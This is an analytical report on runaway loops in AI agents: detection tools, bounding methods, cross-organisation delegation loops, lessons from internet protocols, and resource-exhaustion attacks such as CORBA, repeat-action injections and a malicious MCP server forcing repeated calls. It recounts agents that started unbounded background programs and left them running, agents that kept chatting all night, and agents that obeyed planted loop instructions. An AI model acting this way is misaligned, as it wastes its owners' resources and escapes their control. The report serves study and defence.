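| Repeated tool calls with no limit | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chats with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles with no effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that set off the same process again | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries and tool calls make up nearly half of the faults, and both can occur with a single agent. LangGraph accounts for 23 faults and AutoGen for 22. LlamaIndex has 6, LangChain 5, CrewAI and OpenAI's toolkit 4 each, Google's toolkit 3, and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel 1. These counts don't show which framework is the most dangerous, because a popular framework will appear more often in any sample.

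Precision is the share of reported faults that are real. All six false alarms involved a real feedback path with a limit that IAL-Scan missed, such as a default of three iterations. The high precision also depends on filtering by the language model, since only 68 of the original 340 candidates were real. In two repeat runs, the model kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults, so a single run might miss a few.

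IAL-Scan's recall, the share of all real faults that it finds, is unknown for the whole collection. The researchers also had a coding agent and a plain language model look for the same fault, and these flagged 239 further places, 7 of which were real. IAL-Scan found 68 of the 75 known faults. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects in which it had already found a candidate, and nobody checked the other 6,285 for faults it had missed.

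The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the collection. That figure is best read as a minimum for faults of this kind in these repositories, not as an estimate of how often agents get stuck in runaway loops in use. The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 faults could run up model costs, but they inferred this from the code rather than from bills or logs. The Bisheng loop, for example, would cost little if the model always stopped after three searches.

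Checking only that every step in a workflow has some path to an exit would miss most of these faults. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs this check. It catches a brainstorming workflow in which agents take turns forever because nothing leads out of the cycle. The Bisheng loop would pass because it has a way out. The paper's 18 test workflows can't show how common such cycles are, because the researchers wrote them and included defects on purpose.

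### A calculus with limits built in

IAL-Scan checks existing programs for missing limits. Another approach is to describe agents in a language whose loops always have a limit. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) does this by extending the lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s that builds every program out of functions. A function in the lambda calculus can repeat by receiving itself as an input. Logicians call this construction a fixed point, and ordinarily it can go on forever.

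Liu's version, the bounded fixed point, carries a count. If e is one step of the agent and v is the current state of the run, the rules are

fix₀ e v → v

fixₙ e v → e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v

With n = 3, the agent takes a step and may then continue with a count of 2. The next step can lower the count to 1, and the one after that to 0. At zero, the run returns its current state even if the model requests another step. Liu proves that a run takes at most n steps as long as every model call and tool call finishes.

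The proof also assumes that each step starts at most one further step. That holds for a single agent in a loop but not for an agent that delegates to several others. If every step could start two more, each with the count reduced by one, a limit of 20 would allow 2²⁰ − 1 steps, just over a million. The count would then limit the depth of the tree of steps, as in the earlier example of subagents that start subagents.

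Limiting the number of steps also limits the cost. Liu puts the maximum at the number of steps times the price of the most expensive call, so 20 steps at $0.01 cost no more than $0.20. In Liu's tests, however, a step could include both a model call and a tool call, which doubles the maximum if both cost a cent. The formula also overestimates more when the history grows with each call. In the earlier run of 250 calls, the last call sent 126,500 tokens, so the formula gives 31.6 million input tokens, but the run used 16.1 million. The result is still a usable ceiling if the operator knows how large the last call can get.

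A run can use up its count without succeeding. In Liu's calculus, the tool that ends a finished run also returns the state unchanged, so the result alone may not show whether the agent finished or ran out of steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by reporting "done" only when an independent check has passed, and "halt" when the attempts run out. In one of their own loops, the limit worked correctly, but every run reached it because the agent inside was returning nothing.

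Liu used the calculus to write a linter, a program that checks configuration files for mistakes before anyone runs them. The linter reports an error if a group chat has neither a maximum number of turns or rounds nor a message that would end it. Hou and colleagues are stricter and count a closing message written by a model as an exit but not a bound. A chat that relies on such a message can pass Liu's check and still have the fault.

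The linter reported at least one error in 786 of 835 agent configurations from GitHub, or 94.1%. The most common error, in 483 configurations, was not having the tool that normally ends a run. Nearly all the other errors were missing instructions or a missing model, which developers may supply in the accompanying Python code instead. Most of the 483 configurations could still end a run without the tool, because in 300 the framework had its own way of ending it and another 95 had a step limit. The remaining 88, about a tenth of all 835, had no visible way to stop.

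Even those 88 files may not all contain real faults, so they are worth checking. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of these warnings are false alarms. But when Liu inspected 50 reported errors of all kinds outside CrewAI, only 27 were real. In the rest, the accompanying code or settings supplied what the file seemed to lack. Reading the Python code as well as the configuration raised precision on the same sample to 96%.

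### Predicting a stop and imposing one

Neither tool predicts when a particular agent will stop. No tool could do this for every agent, because Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a method H existed, someone could write a program G that runs H on G's own code, then loops forever if the result is "halts" and halts if the result is "loops forever". H would be wrong about G either way, so no such method can exist.

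This limit applies to agents because they can carry out any computation. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing language model with an external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. *Neural Paging* (2026) spells out the assumptions behind a similar result, including a memory that grows with the input. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) extends universality to models with random, untrained weights. The limit also applies more directly when a user asks an agent to run a program and report back once it finishes, because predicting whether the agent will report back means predicting whether the program will halt.

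As Schuurmans notes, a deterministic model that reads only a limited amount of text is equivalent to a machine with a finite number of states. Such a machine must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one can find out which. This is impractical for real agents because a million-token context drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000,000 possible contents, and most agents can also write to files, which gives them more memory.

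Turing proved that no method can correctly decide for every program whether it halts, but many particular programs are easy to judge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agent systems, therefore goes too far, at least for cost, when it concludes from the halting problem that an agent's risk cannot be quantified in advance. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 at recognizing programs that always halt and 0.97 at recognizing those that may not. But when it correctly identified a program that might run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time.

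A host can limit a run without predicting whether it will finish. The host counts the model calls and stops the run after 250. This works for any agent, including one that runs G, as long as the host also stops any single call that takes too long. However, the host will sometimes stop a run that would have finished on the next call. Since no general method can identify those runs in advance, the owner has to decide how much work to risk losing.

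Predicting whether a run will stop might not be very useful anyway. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a procedure can determine this for a simplified mathematical model of workflows with repairs. But an operator who learns that a run will eventually stop still doesn't know whether it will take ten attempts or ten million, whereas a limit sets a maximum before the run begins.

### Hard cases

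A long search can keep making progress even with no set limit on repetitions. According to InfoQ (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. The agents ran about 2,000 sessions without human intervention and produced a compiler that can build the Linux kernel, for about $20,000. Anthropic published the start of the script that kept each agent going, a loop whose condition is "true". The company attributes the sustained progress to tests, progress tracking and the loop itself, which ran until the agents had met all the success criteria.

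Success criteria aren't an effective bound, because the agents might never have met them. Unless something outside the loop limited the spending, such as a cap on the account, this was a runaway loop by the definition above, even though it produced a working compiler. It seems better to accept this odd result than to add a lack of progress to the definition. Progress is hard to judge from the code, which is why Hou and colleagues exclude loops whose only fault is that they achieve nothing, and a project that is progressing today may get stuck tomorrow. A budget of $25,000 would also have changed the classification without changing the work. Conversely, an agent that repeats the same failed search 25 times and then reaches its limit has wasted money but wasn't in a runaway loop.

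Polling, or repeatedly checking whether something has happened, can become a runaway loop, depending on what each check costs. Suppose an agent is waiting for other software to finish a job. If ordinary code checks every ten minutes and calls the model only when the job is done, the waiting costs almost nothing, so the condition about costly operations isn't met. If every check calls the model and adds to the history, the cost can build up quickly. At one call every ten minutes, the earlier example of 250 calls takes about 42 hours and costs about $80 on Opus 5.5 with the five-minute cache. A three-hour deadline is an effective bound, allowing about 18 checks, but the end of the job isn't one because the job may have crashed.

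Some loops have an effective bound that stops them too late. Suppose a task normally takes 25 calls and its owner sets a limit of 1,000. With the same starting context and growth as before, a run that reaches the limit sends about 252 million input tokens. Without caching, that input costs about $1,007 on Opus 5.5, compared with $0.80 for a normal run. With caching, it costs $53, compared with $0.11. The limit is 40 times the usual number of calls, but the cost without caching is more than 1,200 times as high. A time limit can fail in the same way. The accounting agent spent its $50,000 in under an hour, so a one-hour limit would have been formally effective but saved nothing.

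This is a badly chosen limit rather than a runaway loop, though the difference shrinks as the limit rises. Hou and colleagues treat a path with only a weak bound as uncovered, but they give no number at which a bound becomes weak. A reasonable test is whether the owner could accept the worst loss the limit allows. If the owner's money would run out before the limit is reached, the limit has no practical effect.

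Other services are supposed to run forever. A customer-support agent may wait for messages for years without creating a feedback path, as long as each message comes from a customer with a new question. A limit on each conversation is then enough to prevent a runaway loop. But if the customer is another agent that answers every reply, each reply from the support agent causes another message, creating a feedback path through both. If the customer agent also opens a new conversation whenever the old one reaches its limit, a limit on each conversation no longer stops the loop.

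## Agents that keep answering or delegating to each other

A support agent and a customer's agent can get stuck answering each other even if both work as their developers intended. A developer who checks only one of the agents won't find the loop. IAL-Scan, the tool from Hou and colleagues, looks for cycles within a single project, so it won't find the loop either if the agents' code is in different companies' repositories.

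### How sensible rules combine into a loop

Suppose a shop has a billing agent and a refund agent. Before the billing agent tells anyone whether a payment stands, it has to ask the refund agent whether the shop has refunded it. Before the refund agent says anything about a refund, it has to ask the billing agent whether the payment stands. Each rule prevents a real mistake, such as refunding a payment that never went through. In a graph with an arrow for each question, the two rules form a cycle:

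```
                "Has the shop refunded this?"
               ┌─────────────────────────────┐
               │                             ▼
customer ──▶ billing agent             refund agent
               ▲                             │
               └─────────────────────────────┘
                 "Does this payment stand?"
```

In mutual delegation, each agent gives the other a task that the other can't finish without giving one back. For example, when a customer asks about a second charge of $40, the billing agent sends a question to the refund agent and waits. The refund agent sends back its own question and waits too. The host starts a new run of the billing agent to answer that question. The new run's context doesn't include the customer's message or the earlier question, so the billing agent follows its rule and asks the refund agent again.

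The cost depends on how the host handles the second question to the billing agent. If it starts a new run every time, the chain of waiting runs grows. At 2,000 input tokens per run, 1,000 delegations cost $8 on Opus 5.5 without caching. If the host allows only one run of each agent at a time, the refund agent's question stays in a queue because the billing agent is still waiting for the refund agent. This is called a deadlock, and it costs almost nothing, but the customer never gets an answer. If a timeout makes each agent stop waiting after a minute and repeat its question, the two keep making paid calls without making progress, which is called a livelock.

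The number of possible cycles rises quickly with the number of agents. Five agents that can all ask each other questions have 84 possible cycles, of which 10 involve two agents and the rest involve three, four or five. A developer could remove every cycle by allowing questions in one direction only. But then a refund agent couldn't ask the agent that sent it a request which of two charges the customer meant, so most useful teams keep some cycles and need another way to stop them from running endlessly.

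A writer agent and a reviewer agent can get stuck in a loop even if both are competent. If the reviewer's instructions tell it to find at least one problem in every draft, no draft can pass. Conflicting criteria have the same effect. A reviewer might reject a 300-word summary for being too long, then reject the 200-word version for leaving out a source. When the writer puts the source back, the summary is too long again.

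Conversations cost more than delegations because the history grows. If two agents send each other 250-token messages, each agent's context grows by 500 tokens per call, from its own message and the reply. After 250 exchanges, each agent has made as many calls as in the earlier cost example, at a cost per agent of $64.25 on Opus 5.5 without caching or $3.82 with it. At one exchange per minute, this takes a little over four hours.

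### What each owner can see

A company that owns both agents can compare their logs and see the same question going back and forth. If different companies own the agents, each has only half the record. For example, a travel company's agent might ask a hotel's agent for a room. The hotel's agent asks a payment company's agent to approve the card, and the payment agent asks the travel agent to confirm the purchase. If the travel agent won't confirm until it is sure of the room, it asks the hotel's agent again.

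The travel company's log contains requests to the hotel and requests from the payment company. The travel company can't tell from the log whether one led to the other unless the hotel and the payment company passed on an identifier. The hotel sees a customer who keeps asking for the same room. None of the three sees the total cost, and a company that charges per request may earn money from the repetition.

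*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organization, had private documents and tools, and could reach the others only through messages. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents kept asking another agent for something after being told it was unavailable. In teams that gained new members over time, this grew into rounds of questions among the whole team that never led to a finished answer.

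In one of their legal cases, a simple plan turned into a cycle. A lead agent sent requests to a financial analyst and a technical specialist, who held the expert report. The technical specialist then wrote to the financial analyst and to a communications analyst, who wrote back. The financial analyst answered the lead. The lead waited four times, then filed its memo while the technical specialist was still waiting for the financial analyst. The specialist's assessment never reached the lead.

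The run ended because the lead stopped waiting for the specialists to finish. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that current systems for messages between agents can't distinguish a request in progress from a deadlock. Waiting longer may therefore be useless, and asking again may start another round of messages.

The researchers claim only that failures such as these loops exist, not how often they occur. Many of their runs had the opposite problem, in which the lead agent contacted nobody even though the directory listed agents with the documents it needed. Leads tended to ask for help when the task named what the others held, so a small change in wording could determine whether agents talked.

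### Four attempts to make agents loop

The best-known experiment on such loops is a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to chat, email, stored memory and scheduled jobs. They had unrestricted access to the command line on their own machines. According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents aren't meant for use by several people, so the setup was more permissive than recommended.

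Earlier, the researchers had told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They first had the agent devise a way to track its replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages.

A false alarm prompted the looping experiment. The owner of two agents panicked and shut one down because they seemed to be answering each other endlessly, but a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing. The researchers then tried to create a real loop between two agents, Ash and Flux, which both used the model Kimi K2.5 and talked on the chat service Discord. Someone who didn't own the agents made all the requests.

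The researchers first asked Ash to check its files for recent changes and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.

For the second attempt, the researchers designed a task that would undo its own progress. Ash had to write the time of its latest check into a file and watch the file for signs that it was out of date. Ash wrote two small programs to do this for it, one to update the file and one to monitor it, then started both in the background and reported that setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed problems such as wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

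In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux received its own Discord messages along with Ash's, and mistook its own for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public so the copy could compare it. Ash correctly described the mistake but didn't step in. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation. Flux's own messages carried its user ID, so the host could have filtered them out before the model read them.

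The fourth attempt produced the longest exchange. The researcher told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents started with a question about how agents coordinate, then designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as reusable instructions. Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. According to the current report, the exchange lasted about an hour on February 8, until the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The report doesn't make clear whether Flux's job was one of them.

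Shapira and colleagues conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources. That doesn't fit the first attempt, in which Ash stopped after three minutes as asked. The background programs are probably the more important finding. They use no tokens unless they call a model, so a token budget wouldn't limit them, and they keep running after the conversation that created them ends.

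### Nine days or one hour

Many accounts of this experiment say that the agents talked for nine days and used 60,000 tokens. Both figures come from the first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), published on February 23, which says that the exchange had lasted "at least nine days" and used about 60,000 tokens "so far". Elsewhere, that version says that the conversation went on for more than a week before the owner intervened. The current version says that the agents stopped by themselves after an hour and gives no token count.

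The project's home page, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), gives February 17 as the end of the study, nine days after the relay began. The researchers may have assumed that the exchange was still running then. The page also reproduces a February 22 email in which Wendler suggests having Claude Code compare the case studies with the logs to make sure the paper reported them accurately. This check probably turned up the mistake, although the page doesn't mention a correction. The one-hour figure is better because the current report links its account to the logs.

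The token count can't settle the question because it's unclear what the researchers counted. If they counted only new text, 60,000 tokens would be 120 messages at 500 tokens per message. That could be one message every 30 seconds for an hour or one every 108 minutes for nine days. If they counted all the input, including repeated history, the earlier example would reach 60,000 tokens after about a dozen calls.

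Even if all 60,000 tokens were output tokens, they would cost only $1.20 on Opus 5.5. The experiment shows that a stranger can get two agents to keep each other busy, but it doesn't show that this is expensive.

### Conversations that don't end

Anthropic came across a similar exchange without trying to cause one. Its *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office run by an agent called Claudius, with a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. They discussed business in their own chat channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had been chatting all night and had moved on to "eternal transcendence".

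In the messages Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius replies with an "ultimate final confirmation". A closing message doesn't end a conversation if the other agent has to answer it. Ash had the same problem in a different case study in *Agents of Chaos*. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to block incoming messages.

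In the Vend messages, the agents also give a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes. This isn't good evidence of how long they talked, because it appears in a list of achievements that includes an "infinite pipeline" of business across four continents. Anthropic says it eventually solved the problem with more aggressive prompting. This may have been enough for a small shop, but an instruction to stop chatting doesn't force the models to stop.

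Both agents used the same underlying model, which may have made them more likely to reinforce each other. Different models can get stuck too. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that most conversations between pairs of models were coherent for several turns and then became repetitive, with each model reproducing the other's last message until the experiment's limit of 25 turns. Some conversations reached the limit without becoming repetitive. The models had no task to finish, so the results may overstate the risk for agents that have one.

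In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) gave agents a clear goal, such as booking a hotel room or buying a car, and a tool for ending the conversation. In more than 2,500 conversations, agents sometimes took on their partner's role. For example, a customer's agent began to talk like the hotel. This happened in 5% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task, but 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction. Role confusion therefore doesn't have to cause a loop, at least when a sale or booking provides a natural end. The researchers looked for role confusion only in the completed conversations, so they can't tell whether it helped prevent a transaction in the other 7%.

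Even these conversations used roughly 100 model calls on average. Each agent could take 12 turns, with up to 10 calls per turn, so a conversation between two agents could use up to 240.

Broader studies of failure count repetition but don't usually measure how long it lasts. Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) classified the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, and not recognizing when to stop made up 12.4%. These are shares of recorded failures, not of all runs. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are well behind those of late 2026.

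*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, used the same categories. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so a host that stopped an agent at its first repeated step would have cut short most of the successful runs. The paper also reports 15.7% and 12.4% as results from its own runs, but these figures match the earlier study's to the decimal, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent confirmation.

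### How older networks stop loops

Internet engineers faced this problem long before language models. Routers forward packets of data across a network, and if two routers each list the other as the next stop for a packet, it could bounce between them forever. The 1981 standard for the Internet Protocol, edited by Jon Postel, gives every packet a number that each router must reduce by at least one. A router that brings the number to zero discards the packet. The number can't exceed 255, so even a badly configured network can't forward a packet forever. The standard described the number as a time in seconds, but in practice it counts routers, and the newer version of the protocol calls it a hop limit.

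Later systems use related methods:

| Method | What it records | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Hop limit in internet packets | How many more routers may forward the packet | Every router on the path |
| Relay count in email | One line for each server that has accepted the message | Every server adds a line, and at least one in the loop counts them |
| Label on automatic email | Whether software sent the message without a person's involvement | The sender adds the label and the recipient's software checks it |
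| CDN-Loop header | The names of the delivery networks that have handled a web request | Each network adds its name and keeps the others |
| Recursion detection in AWS Lambda | How many times a function has run in one chain of events | Amazon's services and the customer's code pass on the count |

In his 2008 standard for sending email, John Klensin describes counting the lines that servers add to a message as they relay it as an effective, though rarely optimal, way to detect loops. He recommends a high threshold for rejecting messages, normally at least 100 lines. Ordinary messages pass through far fewer servers, so this limit rarely blocks a legitimate one. Stephen Ludin, Mark Nottingham and Nick Sullivan wrote the CDN-Loop standard in 2019 for content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. If a customer sets two networks to fetch pages from each other,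 a request can loop between them. Each network therefore adds its name to a header in the requests it forwards, and a network that finds its own name there knows that the request has come back. The method fails if any network in the loop removes the header, so the standard forbids networks from letting customers change it.

Hop limits, relay counts and CDN-Loop track a single message as machines forward it. They don't help when a machine answers, because a reply is a new message with a new count. In 2024, Yepeng Pan, Anna Ascheman and Christian Rossow showed how an attacker can exploit this, in an attack called Loop DoS. The attacker sends one server a packet with a second server's address forged as the return address. The first server sends an error message to the second, which can't interpret it and sends back an error of its own. The two servers can keep exchanging errors indefinitely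 without further action by the attacker. The researchers estimated that about 300,000 internet hosts were vulnerable, including servers that look up website names or set computers' clocks.

Each server in such a loop is sensibly programmed to report an error when it can't understand a message. Agents that reply "I didn't understand, could you clarify?" follow the same rule, so two confused agents can get stuck replying to each other without an attacker. An attacker can also exploit the rule, or write a prompt that tells each agent to pass the prompt on to others.

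Email has a rule against such loops. A server that can't deliver a message sends a notice with an empty return address, and if that notice can't be delivered, no server may send another one about it. Keith Moore's *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (2004) extends the idea to vacation responders and similar programs, which should label their messages as automatic and shouldn't answer messages labeled that way. A ban on answering automatic messages would be too strict for agents, which often need to answer each other.

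Moore's other main rule, which may suit agents better, is that a vacation program shouldn't send the same response to the same person more than once within several days. This works even if the other side ignores every standard, because the program only has to check its own record of whom it has answered, and a loop ends when any one member stops. An agent's wording changes from reply to reply, so a comparable rule for agents would have to count replies to each partner rather than look for identical ones.

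Amazon's approach comes closest to what delegation needs. In Lambda, its serverless service, a function can put a message in a queue that triggers the same function again. Since 2023, Amazon has attached a counter to these events and carried it from each one to the next, even though each is a new message. After about 16 runs in the same chain, it stops the next run and notifies the owner. This works only if the customer's code uses a version of Amazon's toolkit that passes the counter on. In 2025 the detection covered Lambda, two messaging services and a file store, but a loop through Amazon's DynamoDB database could go undetected.

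The same method would stop the billing and refund agents. The customer's message would be number zero, and the host would give each new question a number one higher than the message that caused it. The host has to set the number, because a model might omit it or copy it incorrectly. If the host refused question 17, the waiting runs would have to finish without an answer. With 2,000 tokens for each question and 2,500 for each call that receives a reply, 16 runs would cost about 29 cents on Opus 5.5 without caching.

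Sixteen would be too low for many conversations, though. In the *Echoing* experiments, a customer and a seller could exchange 24 messages. The limit of sixteen, like the count in Liu's calculus, restricts only the length of a chain, not the number of agents at each step.

### What agent protocols carry

Two open protocols handle much of the communication between agents and other software. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data. Neither protocol's 2025 specifications included a hop count or a maximum delegation depth.

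A2A gives each task an identifier and groups related tasks under a shared one, which two agents can use to follow their conversation. But if the second agent delegates part of the work to a third, version 0.3 of the protocol doesn't require it to pass on the original identifier, so the first agent has no reliable way to recognize its own request if it comes back. A2A's guidance for companies also recommends standard tracing headers, which carry an identifier from one service to the next. These could help the owners reconstruct a loop afterwards, but they don't include a signal for agents to stop.

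MCP's November 2025 specification offers more protection against runaway use, but only within a single connection. It advises developers to set a timeout on every request, with a maximum that progress messages can't extend. It also allows a tool's server to request use of the client's model, and advises both sides to limit the number of repetitions if that model calls tools. Neither measure covers a chain of requests that passes through several companies.

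Shekkizhar and colleagues' findings suggest that the gap remained in October 2026. They report that final records often couldn't be traced back to the instruction that authorized them, and that fixing this would require tracking in the protocol itself. Changing the message channel didn't consistently change the results. They recommend adding structured fields, including one for the source of information. A structured field could also carry a hop count.

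Developers can add a count without waiting for a new version of either protocol, because both let them attach extra data to a message. A2A also lets them declare that an extension is required. Two companies could agree to send a count and refuse messages that lack one. A company can also limit how many messages its own agent sends per day to each partner that hasn't agreed to this.

Scheduled jobs are harder to cover. If Flux's job finds a message from Ash and starts a new run to answer it, the host may treat that run as the start of a new chain and reset the count to zero. To prevent this, the job would have to store the count from Ash's message and pass it to the new run.

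## Attacks that make agents waste resources

An attacker can set off loops like these deliberately. The attack may increase the number of agents doing useless work, the number of steps each agent takes, or the length of each step. Extra steps do the most damage, unless a turn limit prevents them, because every extra call sends the history again. In the earlier example, one agent sent 200,000 input tokens over 25 calls. Doubling the number of agents would raise the total to 400,000. Doubling the length of each step would raise it to only 350,000, because the starting context stays the same. Doubling the number of steps would raise it to 712,500.

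| What the attack increases | How it works | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents affected | A message makes each agent repeat itself and pass the message on | One message to the group, or one agent in it |
| Number of steps | A request or a tool keeps giving the agent a reason to continue | The user's request, a tool the agent uses, or both |
| Length of each step | A request or planted text leads to very long replies or reasoning | A request, other text the model reads, or the model's training |

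### Spreading from agent to agent

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, describe a message that spreads through a group of agents like a virus. The name stands for "contagious recursive blocking attack". An agent counts as blocked if, from some moment on, it always gives the same useless response. If the malicious prompt P reaches agent a at time t₀, and R is the useless response, the definition is

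a(P) = R at every time t ≥ t₀

The attack is recursive because the response contains the instruction that produced it. The agent receives its own output as input, so it gives the same response at the next step. It is also contagious because the agent sends this response to its neighbors, which start doing the same. If every agent obeyed, the message would eventually block all the agents the first one can reach, directly or through others.

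The researchers measured the share of agents blocked and the number of turns until that share reached its peak. They tested groups of three, five and ten agents in two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with all agents seeing the same chat history. Each setting had ten trials, and each trial started with a randomly chosen agent. For comparison, they used a simpler command that told an agent to repeat its last action many times and ask the others to do so too. With ten agents, the average shares blocked were:

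| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler command | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

On GPT-3.5-turbo, CORBA did worse than the simpler command in both frameworks and at all three group sizes. The gap was largest with five agents on AutoGen, where CORBA blocked 22% of agents and the simpler command blocked 74%. Over ten trials, 22% is 11 of 50 agents, or about one per trial, so the message rarely spread beyond the agent where it started. CORBA also did worse on Gemini with three agents. Across all 24 combinations of model, framework and group size, CORBA did better in 14, tied in 2 and did worse in 8.

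CORBA's advantage was clearer when agents could message only their neighbors. The researchers connected the agents in a chain, a ring, a tree, a star and a random network. CORBA blocked between 57% and 98% of the agents, compared with 32% to 82% for the simpler command, and it blocked more agents for every model in every arrangement. It peaked soonest in the star, after about four turns compared with about six in the random network, probably because a single central agent can pass the message to all the others.

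With only ten trials per setting, small differences such as 54% against 53% mean little. Agents in the same trial also infect one another, so a hundred agents in ten trials aren't a hundred independent results. The speed figures for the shared chats may reflect the order in which the agents spoke. The average time to the peak was exactly 1.6, 1.8 or 1.9 turns, depending only on the size of the group, and was the same for all four models, even where CORBA blocked just 22% of the agents. All four models are well behind those of late 2026, which may be less likely to follow a planted instruction.

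Neither metric measures how much money the attack wastes. Suppose ten blocked agents share a chat, and each replies with 50 tokens per round. Each agent's history grows by 500 tokens per round, the same as in the earlier example. On Opus 5.5 without caching, 25 rounds would cost $0.80 per agent, or $8 in total, and 250 rounds would cost about $640 in total. Stopping the group after 25 rounds would therefore limit the loss to $8 even if the attack blocked every agent, although the group would get no work done.

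*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) mostly studied agents working alone. The researchers added the simpler command, an instruction to repeat the previous action, to ordinary requests and counted how many tasks the agents failed to complete. In 144 test cases with simulated tools, the failure rate rose from 15% to 59% on GPT-3.5-turbo, from 9% to 32% on GPT-4, and from 11% to 88% on Claude 2. The researchers also built two working agents, an email agent that failed 90% of the time and a data-file agent that failed 85% of the time. Their summary for a November 2025 conference presentation again reported failure rates above 80% in several scenarios.

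An attacker needs control of the user's request to reach those high rates. When the researchers put the loop instruction in an incoming email instead, the email agent failed only 20% of the time. The data agent ignored instructions in its files, and neither agent followed instructions planted in its memory. An outsider who can only send an email or a file therefore has a much weaker attack than those rates suggest.

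In multi-agent tests, the attacker controlled one agent and used it to try to disrupt others. The loop attack succeeded 30% of the time between email agents, and 80% when a data agent passed its results to an email agent. The data agent had resisted instructions in its files, but it could still pass the attack on when the attacker gave it orders directly. A developer who tests agents only one at a time could miss this.

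Failure rates also don't measure how many resources an attack wastes. An agent that reaches its limit after ten calls and one that reaches it after a thousand each count as one failure.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a defense they call self-examination, in which the model checks an instruction before acting on it. When they asked the model whether the instruction was harmful or broke the rules, it caught every attempt to steal data but none of the loop attacks. When they asked whether the instruction was meant to cause a malfunction, the model caught 20% of the loop attacks if it saw the complete request, and none if it saw only the part the attacker added. The low detection rates aren't surprising, since an instruction to repeat an action a hundred times can be legitimate, for example when someone has a hundred invitations to send.

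CORBA's tests of defenses had similar results. A model that monitored the agents' messages stopped the attack less than a quarter of the time. The monitor's instructions named violence and pornography and mentioned other safety hazards only in general terms, so it wasn't set up to detect pointless repetition.

### Long runs that still give the right answer

Users are likely to notice when an agent fails, but they have less reason to check a run that ends with the right answer. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this. The attacker runs a tool server, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When a user asks an ordinary question and the agent calls the tool, the server reports that the job is in progress and requests another call. Each call must include a long piece of filler text. After a set number of calls, the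 server returns the correct result and the agent answers the user.

An attack that causes several replies gets around the limit on how much a model can write in one reply. If that limit is M tokens, an attack that causes n replies can produce up to n × M tokens. In these experiments, M was 16,384.

The researchers tested six models on 464 questions from two collections. Under attack, the models wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens per question. Depending on the model and collection, 76% to 96% of the attacked runs both made the long series of calls and ended with the right answer. Without the attack, the models completed 84% to 100% of the tasks. The extra work also slowed other users of the same hardware by about half.

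An attack's amplification factor is the ratio of the resources used under attack to those used in a comparison run. The highest in this study was 658, for Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 output tokens instead of 87. The paper calls this an increase in cost per query, but the figure counts only output tokens, and agents also pay for input. If the starting context is 2,000 tokens and the attack adds six tool calls of equal length, then at Opus 5.5 prices without caching, the normal run would cost about 2 cents and the attacked run about $2.00. The cost ratio is roughly 110 rather than 658, mainly because input makes up most of the cost of the normal run.

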